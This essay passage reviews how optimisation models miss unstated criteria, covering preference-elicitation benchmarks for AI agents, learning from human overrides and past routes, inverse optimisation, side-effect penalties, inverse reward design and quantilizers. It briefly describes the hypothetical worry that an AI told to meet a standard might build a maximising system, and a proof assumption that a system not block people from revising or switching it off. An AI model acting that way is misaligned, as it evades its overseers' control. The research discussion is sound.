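A general question can't reveal a triggered preference, because the person has no preference to report until something prompts it. A nurse may not mind early shifts until she sees that a proposed shift starts before her first bus. In *ACCORD*, the simulated user reveals a triggered preference only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. A specific question about a feature, such as carbon-fibre plates, would presumably be enough, but only because it tells the user that the feature exists.

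The table shows how fully the agents' purchases and bookings satisfied each kind of preference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
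| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The scores for flexible preferences overstate the agent's performance, because an unmet preference still earns partial credit. The travel scores for triggered preferences may also be too high. The agent chooses from about 14 options in each category, and only one satisfies everything the user wants. If the agent finds that option by asking about other preferences, it satisfies the triggered preference without discovering it. This is much less likely in the shop, which has 1.2 million products. The low shopping scores are therefore better evidence of how hard triggered preferences are to discover, although they are based on only about 35 of them.

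The agents had plenty of information they could have shared. In the shop, Claude took an average of 23 actions, such as searching, but sent the user only about two messages. Telling the agents to consider what they didn't know about the user's preferences barely changed Claude's score for triggered preferences in either setting, but it raised GPT-5.1's shopping score from 0.18 to 0.30, a gain of about four preferences. No agent met all of a user's preferences in more than 30% of scenarios. All five models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be better at volunteering useful facts.

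### Missing numbers, missing rules and missing criteria

Other systems ask questions before they propose anything. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) deals with numbers missing from a written problem description. When a language model turns the description into a program for a solver, it guesses any missing figures. SAILOR looks for numbers in the program that don't appear in the description, asks the user for the true values, inserts them and solves again.

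Sadeghi and colleagues tested this on 1,723 problems from seven collections. When the program asked questions, the solver's result matched the correct objective value in 27.0% to 87.6% of problems, depending on the collection, compared with 5.6% to 34.2% when it kept its guesses. The program asked only 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem on average, but the simulated user always supplied the exact number.

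SAILOR can ask for a missing number only if the program already has a place for it. If the ward's model minimises cost plus v euros per quick return, and v is a guess, SAILOR would ask for v. But if the model minimises cost alone, there is no guessed value for quick returns for SAILOR to ask about. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair a model with the wrong structure.

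A person may also forget to mention a fact, even one they know well. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner who reports a factory's regular capacity but forgets its scheduled overtime. The model may then recommend outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself. The paper's system first checks whether the rest of the description supplies the correction, and asks the planner only if it doesn't.

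In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find missing objectives, constraints and assumptions. They hid about half of the eligible facts, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point, in 100 problem descriptions. An agent succeeded only if it asked about every important hidden fact before declaring itself ready to build the model. The best model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 58.3% of attempts, although the problems averaged fewer than two hidden facts each. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 44.9% when it had to offer multiple-choice answers.

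The agent kept a running list of gaps in six categories, such as objectives, time limits and whether a rule is absolute, and used it to choose its questions. With multiple-choice answers, this raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but the number of questions rose from 2.4 to 10.0. With open questions, the success rate rose only from 47.2% to 53.8%, and the agent stopped too early in 41% of attempts. In all these problems, the simulated user already knew the answer and would give it if asked.

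The weakest results are for criteria of taste. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models by having them interview simulated clients who wanted a website. The clients had 632 unstated requirements, split fairly evenly between function, content and visual style. The best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of them. It found 48% of the requirements about function and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about style. No other model did better on style.

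A plain question about colours or layout ought to uncover some of these preferences, so the models apparently weren't asking even that. They also couldn't show anything, because the test allowed them only to ask one question at a time or end the interview. A client who can't describe a style might recognise it in a sketch, but this test couldn't measure that.

### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers wrote all of the simulated users' preferences into the instructions before the conversations began. Even a triggered preference was already there, hidden, with a rule for when to reveal it. The tests therefore measure how well an agent uncovers existing preferences. They don't show whether a real parent would form a new preference on seeing a schedule, or would still hold it a week later.

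Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 interviews with real people, comparing at each turn whether the person and the simulation revealed a requirement. The simulation revealed a requirement in 8% of the turns where the person had not, and revealed none in 13% of the turns where the person had. It therefore matched real people fairly closely on when they reveal requirements. But the interviewers' questions were fixed in advance, so the check couldn't show how real clients would have responded in a different conversation.

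Ceyhan describes a meeting scheduler by Lawless and colleagues (2024) that combines a language model with a solver and lets people revise their preferences after they see a proposed time. In Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues' *LAPPI* (2025), people planned a trip by talking to a language model, which suggested sights and scored them by the traveller's interests, for example 5 points for a museum and 1 for a market. A solver then chose a route within the time available. These routes kept closer to the time limit than those participants made with ordinary tools or by prompting a language model.

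The participants could change the list of sights and their scores, but the objective function was always the total score of the places visited. A traveller who saw the proposed route might realise that three museums in one day are too many. Lowering the museums' scores could take some of them off the route, but it would also understate how much the traveller wants to see the first one.

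## What can be learned from past choices and overrides?

An override is a change that a person makes to a solution the optimiser proposed, such as a driver leaving the planned route or a ward manager swapping two shifts. Unlike an interview or a conversation, an override doesn't require anyone to put a criterion into words. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) reports that drivers tend to keep to routes they use often, even when these are slower, mainly because they consider traffic, parking and fuel stations, which the objective function leaves out. But a driver who kept to a familiar road out of habit would behave the same way. Other overrides are mistakes or come from distrust of algorithms, so somebody still has to work out which ones point to a missing criterion.

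### Amazon's delivery routes

Amazon's software computes a route for each van, but drivers often deviate from it. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model.

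Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the data and their winning entry. Amazon released 6,112 real routes with an average of 148 stops. Cook and colleagues tested their method on 1,107 of these, which Amazon had rated as high quality and which had no failed deliveries. By Amazon's travel-time estimates, the drivers' routes took an average of 12,250 seconds, which is 23 minutes (12.9%) longer than the average of 10,853 seconds for the fastest possible routes.

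The drivers may not have wasted those 23 minutes. The estimates cover only travel between stops, so they would miss any time a driver saved by parking once for several deliveries. The comparison also can't favour the drivers, because it measures their travel time against that of the fastest route. Amazon did not disclose how it rated quality, so the data don't show whether the drivers' changes improved the deliveries. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the cost of the routes, since a route that suits the driver may be expensive.

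Cook and colleagues compared the fastest routes with the drivers' routes to find out what the fastest ones lacked. The clearest difference was that drivers mostly finished one zone before starting the next. Zones are small areas of about seven stops that Amazon labels with codes such as A-2.1E. The team added this as a rule, compared the routes again and looked for the next difference. The competition's score measures how far a route's order of stops is from the driver's, with 0 for a perfect match.

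| Predicted route | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Fastest route | 0.070 |
| Fastest route that finishes each zone before the next | 0.049 |
| The same, with rules about the order of zones | 0.020 |
| The same, with the driver's actual order of zones | 0.005 |

Finishing each zone before starting the next adds 3.5% to the travel time of the fastest route, about a quarter of the drivers' extra travel time. But this may not be the drivers' own preference, because they started from routes that Amazon's software had proposed, and Amazon kept those secret. The order of zones could come from the software, or from the way warehouses sort parcels and load vans. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of what they recovered was driver behaviour and how much was Amazon's planning. A company that wants to learn from overrides therefore needs to keep the proposed solution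 as well as the final one.

### Do overrides improve results?

An override can reveal a fault in the model even when it makes the result worse. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. An algorithm told the packers which box to use and the order in which to pack the items. Such algorithms are designed to fill the box as fully as possible. The packers deviated from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

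Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly. The researchers then wrote an algorithm that anticipated the departures and randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. Among packages where a departure was likely, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The old algorithm seems to have omitted how hard a tightly filled box is to pack, which the overrides revealed even though they slowed the work down.

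Evidence from shops is mixed. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers kept postponing orders that an automatic system recommended, and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. It suggests that behavioural biases may explain this, but managers might also have good reason to postpone an order, such as a full stockroom or nobody free to unpack the delivery. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when there was little past data or conditions were uncertain. Their overrides could do harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives.

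A forecast is fairly easy to check, because actual sales later show whether the manager or the model was closer. A company can measure the effect of other overrides by carrying out some and blocking the rest. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues designed such an experiment with prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries. They limited the risk to the business by blocking only price changes that an algorithm predicted would do relatively badly, so the experiment tests weak overrides rather than typical ones.

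Such an experiment also has to measure the right outcome. If a hospital judged a manager's changes to a minimum-cost roster by cost alone, no change that met the model's constraints could look like an improvement, even if the nurses slept much better.

### Working back from choices to weights

Ordinary optimisation finds the best solution for given weights, while inverse optimisation starts with a solution that somebody chose and searches for weights that would have made it the best.

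Suppose a driver repeatedly takes a 22-minute route instead of a 20-minute one that needs a left turn across traffic. Let w be the number of minutes the driver would give up to avoid the turn. If the choice is optimal, then 22 ≤ 20 + w, so w is at least 2. This choice sets no upper limit on w, but a choice to accept the turn would. If the driver elsewhere takes a 20-minute route with such a turn instead of a 25-minute route without one, then 20 + w ≤ 25, so w is at most 5.

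Real choices are rarely so consistent. If the driver once makes the turn to save one minute, w can be at most 1, which contradicts the first result. The method then looks for a weight that minimises the total shortfall, where a choice's shortfall is how much worse it is than the best alternative. With w = 1.5, the first and last choices each fall short by half a minute, and no other value brings the total below one minute.

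A van with 148 stops has far too many possible routes to compare one by one. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, use a procedure that finds the relevant alternatives as it goes:

1. Choose some weights and solve the model with them.
2. If the result scores better than the person's actual choice, add it to a list of rivals.
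3. Find the weights that minimise the total shortfall of the actual choices against the rivals listed so far.
4. Solve again with these weights, and repeat until no new rival appears.

By the same reasoning, if a manager replaces roster A with C and later declines to pay for D, avoiding a quick return is worth between 30 and 1,350 euros to that manager.

### When the real reason is not a candidate

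The driver's choices revealed a value for left turns only because left turns were already in the model. If the model included only minutes, the 22-minute route would be worse, and no positive weight on minutes could explain choosing it. Similarly, no positive weights on cost and quick returns can explain a manager's choice of roster E, which is worse than C on both. The manager may have made a mistake or may value E's regular weekdays, but the calculation doesn't show which.

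Inverse optimisation may also attribute the driver's choice to the wrong feature. Suppose the model counts traffic lights but not left turns, and the 22-minute route has one fewer light. Inverse optimisation would then assign a value of at least two minutes to avoiding a light. The next plan might detour round lights the driver doesn't mind and still include the left turn.

Holani and colleagues show that the method can fail badly when the right candidate is missing. They simulated a planner who allocates 15 products to three factories to maximise total return, with no factory making more than five products. Their first inverse model had three candidate objectives, including total return, but no limit on the number of products per factory. After 500 examples, it weighted all three objectives equally, at 1.00, so it failed to identify the one the planner was maximising. Its predictions were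 poor whenever the planner's limit strongly affected the plan.

The second version included a candidate rule for each limit from 1 to 15 products. It gave total return a weight of 48.80 and the other two objectives 1.00 each, and put large weights on the five-product limit at all three factories. The average error on new plans fell below 0.5% of the available production time. The method found the right limit only because the researchers had already thought that planners might limit the number of products.

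The result was similar for Amazon's routes. Learning a separate cost for travel between each pair of zones reduced the error score from 0.063 to 0.057. Adding rewards for staying within larger groups of zones, which the researchers built from the zone codes, reduced it to 0.053. Without those rewards, even after training, the predicted routes moved between groups at least 11% more often than the drivers did.

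Cook and colleagues' winning entry had scored 0.025 with more rules of this kind, which people found by studying routes that their current model could not explain. Unexplained choices show an analyst where to look or whom to ask, but the analyst has to supply the new candidate criterion. A program can also learn a feature by asking questions, as in the "restful" roster example, but then it needs more than a record of choices.

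### Copying past plans

A company can also reproduce its planners' habits without finding the reasons for them. Canoy and Guns (2019), in *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions*, worked with a small transport company. They observed that route planners heavily modify their software's plans or adapt an old plan that worked. Their method estimates from past plans how likely each stop is to follow another.

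Suppose vans have left a bakery eight times, going next to a school six times, to a pharmacy twice and never to a hotel. The method adds one imaginary trip to each link, so that an unused link is unlikely but not impossible. The probabilities are then 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11. The method uses the negative logarithm of each probability as the link's cost, which gives 0.45 for the school, 1.30 for the pharmacy and 2.40 for the hotel. Minimising the sum of these costs maximises the product of the probabilities, so an ordinary routing program can find the most probable plan.

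If planners send vans from the bakery to the school because the school's gate closes at ten, the program will tend to do the same, even though nobody has entered the closing time. In effect, every pair of stops is a candidate feature. But if a new customer's gate also closes at ten, the program has no past trips to that customer to learn from.

In *Learn-n-Route*, Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) tested an improved version on 201 daily plans from the company, giving recent days the most weight. They kept 49 days for testing and also tried mixing the learned probabilities with others that favour short distances.

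| Plan | Stops on the wrong route | Planners' links missing | Average distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 43.7% | 73.8% | 395 |
| 20% past plans, 80% distance | 19.7% | 22.5% | 413 |
| Past plans only | 17.0% | 19.5% | 421 |
| Planners' own plans | – | – | 412 |

The planners chose routes about 4% longer than those in the distance-only plans, presumably to gain something else. Copying past plans alone matched their choices best but produced longer routes than their own. Canoy and colleagues therefore recommend the 20% mixture, which keeps most of that agreement with routes about as long as the planners'.

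Agreement with past plans doesn't show that those plans were good. Planners often reuse old plans, so a link may be common because somebody chose it once and nobody reconsidered it. Past plans also go out of date. When the company's daily stops fell suddenly from about 35 to 25, prediction errors rose sharply. The version that gave recent days the most weight recovered fastest.

### Language models that infer preferences

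Language models can suggest reasons for a person's choices that nobody has listed in advance. If someone books cheap restaurants, visits free attractions and rents compact cars, a language model may work out from general knowledge that they probably want an economy flight. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MPT. Each of its 4,695 requests leaves out a detail, such as the class of a flight, which the assistant has to infer from the user's earlier choices.

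In recall tasks, the user has made the same choice several times before. In induction tasks, the user has made that choice only once, but their other choices suggest the same preference. In transfer tasks, the user has never made that choice, as in the flight example. The table gives the average results of five language models, on a scale from 0 to 100, for requests that came without a conversation to provide clues.

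| Information given to the model | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Organised notes on the history (A-MEM) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| A tested description of the user's preferences (PREFINE) | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

In PREFINE, the researchers' own method, a language model writes a description after each session of what the user seems to prefer, and a second step checks it against all the earlier choices. If the description fails, the model revises it. In a test with three of the models, five rounds of revision without the check gave an average score of 13.4 on requests without conversation, well below the 29.7 the models achieved with the full history. With the check, the score was 57.9.

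Even the best method did poorly on transfer, the task most like finding a new criterion. Newer, stronger models may do better, but the benchmark is also easier than real life in some ways. It covers only five preferences, such as low cost and saving energy, and each appears directly in recorded details such as a price range. The researchers also made sure that more choices supported the preference than went against it. If a real traveller chose cheap hotels because they were near a relative's home, and the records held only prices, a model would probably infer that the traveller wanted to save money.

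Asking users a few questions can work better than relying on their choices alone. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a method in which a language model asks up to ten questions and writes the answers as rules. The paper compares CLIPR with TidyBot, which derives rules from examples of the user's choices, and CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections. The table shows how often each method picked the option that a simulated user preferred, averaged over four language models.

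| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| Example choices (TidyBot) | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Corrections (CIPHER) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
| Questions, then feedback (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

Example choices helped a lot in the kitchen but hardly at all with fetching objects. The fetching task depended on rankings within ten categories, such as which soda the user likes best, and 11 examples can reveal only a few of these rankings. In tidying, CLIPR's lead over CIPHER was small compared with the variation between language models. The preferences were invented, but a study with 30 people gave similar results. CLIPR was right 84.0% of the time in familiar situations and 87.3% in new ones, while CIPHER was right 61.4% and 80.5% of the time.

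CLIPR also tracks how often the user accepts its choices. If accuracy falls well below its running average, the language model decides whether to ask the user another question. CLIPR adopts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the current one on the decisions the user has judged since the last check. Similarly, if ward managers suddenly began changing many more early shifts, asking them why might reveal that the first bus now runs later.

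Apart from its first check, however, CLIPR reacts only to sudden drops, so a criterion that was missing from the start could cause the same number of errors every month without triggering a question. The ward would therefore also need to ask about the changes that managers make month after month.

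## What should an optimiser do about criteria nobody has named?

A solver can't score solutions on a criterion missing from its model, but a modeller can make it less likely to choose a solution that does badly on that criterion. The modeller can have the solver stay close to present arrangements, avoid solutions unlike any the modeller has tested, settle for a good solution instead of the best, or optimise an objective that people revise at intervals. Each of these defaults protects some unnamed criteria but not others. They are needed because there are good reasons to doubt that a model could include everything people care about.

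### Could a model include every criterion?

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that public planning problems are "wicked", meaning, among other things, that they have no definitive formulation. The facts a planner needs depend on the solutions the planner has in mind. Someone who traces poverty to a lack of skills will want to know about schools, while someone who traces it to ill health will want to know about clinics. To list every relevant fact in advance, a planner would first have to think of every possible solution. Applying this to optimisation, Rittel and Webber called setting up the constraints and the measure of performance "the wicked part of the problem", and thought it very likely more essential than the search for an optimum.

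Boston's school start times are an example. Whether a school day that ends at 1:55 p.m. harms a family depends partly on whether the district expands its after-school programmes, a solution the timetable model doesn't include.

The statistician Leonard Savage set a similar limit on his own theory of rational choice in 1954. Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world". In a small world, a person can work through every future possibility before choosing, and correct any judgements that conflict. A nurse thinking about next year's rosters can't do that, because she would have to foresee things like a change to the bus timetable.

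Binmore writes mainly about probability, so this is only indirect evidence about missing criteria, but his comparison with geometry applies well to them. The angles of a small triangle drawn on the ground add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, while those of a triangle covering much of the Earth add up to far more. Similarly, a model that leaves things out may be accurate for small changes to a roster and badly wrong for large ones.

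Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract, which rarely covers every eventuality. The parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply implied terms. A worker paid for each box moved will walk round a vase in the way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded the same way would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that incomplete objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, and that AI systems will need a way to draw on outside norms.

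Language models have since learned many such norms from human writing, and would probably avoid the vase without being told to. They do much worse with criteria specific to one person, as in Yoon, Kim and Kim's 2026 tests on choices that a user had never made.

Bertsimas and colleagues were more optimistic about Boston. Their objective function was a weighted sum, so families' concerns could be added to it as further objectives. That works for any concern somebody can name and measure, but it doesn't mean a model could include every concern, because someone has to name each one first. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to.

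Each added criterion also makes the model harder to specify. A weighted sum of 20 criteria needs 19 exchange rates between them, which is manageable because rough figures are often good enough. But a weighted sum assumes that the value of one criterion never depends on another. If it does, the model may need a further number for each of the 190 pairs. Lee and colleagues suspected that something like this dependence was why their weights predicted shift workers' choices so poorly.

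Collecting the data for a criterion can be harder than choosing its weight. Boston had 125 schools and asked parents about 11 possible start times, so a criterion that scores each school separately needs up to 1,375 figures, one for each school at each start time. A criterion about families with children at two schools needs a count for each of 7,750 pairs of schools. Enrolment records could supply those counts, but no record shows which parents can change their working hours.

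### Staying close to the present state

When a nurse falls ill, a ward may want a new roster that changes as few shifts as possible, so a modeller can add a penalty for each shift that differs from the current roster. The penalty also protects criteria that nobody has named, provided the current roster meets them. Suppose the ward currently uses roster C and the model includes only cost. Without the penalty, the solver switches to roster A, which saves 150 euros but changes six shifts and adds five quick returns. With any penalty above 25 euros per changed shift, the solver keeps C and avoids the extra quick returns, even though the model has no term for them.

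The charge also preserves faults. If the ward now works roster A, the solver keeps it. Adding the proper penalty of 100 euros per quick return makes C better than A by 350 euros, but a charge above about 58 euros per switched shift still blocks the move to C. In Boston, a charge for change would have protected the families who already had the best start times.

A count of changes also gives every change the same weight. One switched shift may make no difference to a nurse, while another may stop her taking her child to school. Rittel and Webber warn that small improvements can make larger ones harder. In their example, computerising an office process cuts costs but entrenches the existing organisation and makes it more expensive to change. A ward that fine-tunes its rosters around the same shift times every month could similarly make those times harder to change.

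AI researchers have tried similar penalties on a robot's side effects. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compared two of them in small simulated worlds. One penalises any difference from the robot's starting state. The other, relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing, so irreversible changes receive the largest penalties.

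Shah and colleagues also proposed a third method, which uses the present state as evidence. If people have been living somewhere, its condition partly reflects what they want. Suppose a robot finds an intact vase in a room that Alice has crossed five times, and half of her convenient routes run through the spot where it stands. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have had a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that started with even odds should therefore be 97% sure that she cares. The actual method applies the same reasoning to weights on many features. It adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that could have led to the present state, and looks for the weights that make this state most likely.

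The table shows whether the robot did what Alice wanted in each test. The robot's stated reward left out something she cared about in every test except one version of the battery test.

| What Alice wanted | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a toy train that moves by itself | No | Yes | Yes |
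| Go on collecting apples | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, with the train in the reward | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, without the train in the reward | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's own route | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second test, the robot with the penalty for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. The battery tests show a more general weakness, since both penalties discourage the robot from using up a battery even though Alice wants the train to run. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly point out that if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

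Inference failed in the last test because Alice would never have passed the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because its inference then included routes on which the vase would have been in her way. From these, it inferred that she had probably avoided the vase.

The method can also infer preferences that people don't have. In the battery tests, one battery was gone and the train was running, so the robot inferred both that Alice wanted a running train and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence couldn't distinguish between the two. This error is more serious when the present state came about by accident. Boston never enforced its rotation of start times, so a program that assumed families had arranged the existing times would wrongly infer that families preferred them. The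 method can miss real preferences too. Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot a hand-written list of relevant features and full knowledge of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models, and its program reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. But that state came from a robot already performing the skill optimally, and few wards' rosters would be considered optimal.

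### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* drove into lava because its designer had never tested it on terrain with lava. The paper's remedy is to treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the tested environments, and to remain uncertain about everything else. It assumes that designers tend to write formulas that work well where they test them. If the true objective is w, then

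probability of writing formula F ∝ e^(β × value, according to w, of the behaviour that F produced in testing).

A higher β means more trust in the designer's skill. An objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it assign the same value to behaviour on lava-free terrain, so they explain the formula equally well and both remain plausible. The robot then chooses the plan whose worst result under any plausible objective is best.

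Suppose a modeller wrote and tested the ward's cost-only model when there were no late shifts, so no roster could include a quick return. The ward then introduces late shifts. The modeller can't tell from the tests how much avoiding a quick return is worth, and treats anything from 0 to 200 euros as plausible. At 200 euros, the full cost is 11,200 euros for A, 11,080 for B, 10,350 for C and 11,500 for D. A cautious solver therefore chooses C, which costs 150 euros more than the cheapest roster if quick returns turn out not to matter.

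That result depends on the reference point, which is easy to overlook. The calculation above compares each roster with an imaginary one that has no quick returns and costs nothing. Suppose the solver instead compares each roster with A, the one the ward already works. C costs 150 euros more than A and has five fewer quick returns. Its worst case is now that quick returns don't matter, which would make it 150 euros worse than A. B and D are also worse than A in their worst cases, so the solver keeps A. *Inverse Reward Design* discusses several reference points, including the robot's initial state, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. In the paper's trials, comparing plans with the average behaviour seen in testing worked best.

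In the simulated trials, the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, while lava covered 5% of the new maps. The robot that took its reward literally often drove into the lava. The cautious robot largely avoided it, even when its data had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. The cautious robot did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because lava then got one of those familiar labels. Similarly, if a ward's data record which days a nurse works but not which hours, a cautious optimiser can't prevent quick returns because it can't detect them.

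This kind of caution rules out good surprises as well as bad ones. The paper gives the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid because nobody had tested it. Similarly, a cautious solver would never propose an untried shift pattern that the nurses might love. The paper suggests that the robot ask its designer about unfamiliar things. That could work well for lava, but a new roster may be unfamiliar in hundreds of ways, and the solver can't tell which ones people would mind.

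### Settling for good enough

Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop work on a problem when they run out of time, money or patience, and then call the result good enough. The economist Herbert Simon had already developed a similar idea into a theory of choice called satisficing, in which people accept an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best.

A ward could accept any roster that costs at most 10,200 euros, 2% more than the optimum. Rosters A, B, C and E all meet this standard, so satisficing allows C but doesn't favour it. A solver that looks for low costs may well find A first. A further worry is that an AI system told to reach a standard could do so by building another system that maximises. *New paper* (2015), a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, describes this worry and introduces an alternative by MIRI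 researcher Jessica Taylor.

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top share q. For a ward, the base could be the rosters that experienced managers would draw up by hand. A 10% quantilizer would pick at random from the cheapest tenth.

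This limits the harm done to omitted criteria. Picking from the top 10% makes each roster in that group ten times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If the harm from a roster is never negative, the expected harm can therefore be at most ten times what it was under the base distribution. In general,

expected harm ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

In an invented example, managers' rosters cost between 10,000 and 12,000 euros, with every cost in that range equally likely. One in a thousand has a flaw that the model can't detect and that does 50,000 euros of harm, so the expected harm is 50 euros per roster. In the table, all the flawed rosters are among the cheapest, which is the worst case.

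| Share sampled | Average cost (€) | Greatest expected harm (€) | Total (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (managers' own rosters) | 11,000 | 50 | 11,050 |
| 20% | 10,200 | 250 | 10,450 |
| 10% | 10,100 | 500 | 10,600 |
| 1% | 10,010 | 5,000 | 15,010 |
| 0.1% | 10,001 | 50,000 | 60,001 |

Most of the saving comes from mild selection. Going from 10% to 1% saves another 90 euros but raises the possible harm by 4,500. If the flaw were unrelated to cost, the expected harm would stay at 50 euros in every row, but the ward cannot know in advance whether the two are related.

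Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the stated objective. But the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, so a quantilizer protects people much better from rare disasters than from everyday nuisances. *When to use quantilization* defends relying on the base distribution because people may forget to include some possible failures in an objective, but they ought not to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If they do leave out a common mistake, such as quick returns, the bound can be too loose to help. For example, if managers' rosters average two quick returns, the bound for a 10% quantilizer is 20, which permits even roster A with its six.

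Repetition also weakens the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose managers give a particular nurse every Sunday shift in one month out of ten. If they decide each month independently, the chance that they do so twelve months running is one in a trillion. But if those rosters happen to be the cheapest tenth, a 10% quantilizer picks one every month, and the nurse works every Sunday of the year even though each month's roster is ordinary on its own. Sampling whole years at a time would restore the original bound, but few wards have enough past years to sample from.

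Developers who train language models on human feedback often use a related safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the change over the new model's actions, so a large increase in one action's probability adds little if the action remains rare. Raising that probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, and scaling the others down proportionally, adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. A 10% quantilizer has a much larger divergence, 2.3, but never makes any action more than ten times as likely as it was originally.

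Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 that limiting an AI system's capability by the right amount can prevent a catastrophe, which supports the general idea of optimising less. However, their theorem covers objectives that score only the outcome, while a quantilizer also takes account of how ordinary the action is. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose what share of actions a quantilizer should sample from.

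### Revising the objective at intervals

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe parties who leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to learn more later and plan to renegotiate. They suggest that AI designers could do the same with an objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising an incomplete proxy drives the omitted criteria to their minimum, and that revising the proxy can prevent this damage. Both remedies they analysed assume that the proxy correctly values the criteria it includes.

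The first remedy is to hold every omitted criterion at its present value. Any gain in the proxy score is then a gain in utility, because nothing else has changed. In the content feed, this prevents all harm but produces no gain. The feed already uses all of its users' attention, so with diversity and well-being fixed, revenue can rise only if engagement falls by a larger amount. The remedy also requires the system to hold criteria constant without being told what they are, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is fundamentally difficult.

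In the second remedy, people choose a new proxy at regular intervals. Each time, it contains the criteria with the highest sensitivity, or utility per unit of resource. The proof that this improves utility needs several further assumptions:

- The system lowers an omitted criterion only to raise one in the proxy.
- It changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy.
- It does nothing to prevent people from revising the proxy or switching it off.
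- Utility has no increasing returns, and the constraint has no falling marginal costs.

Without the first assumption, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the system off immediately.

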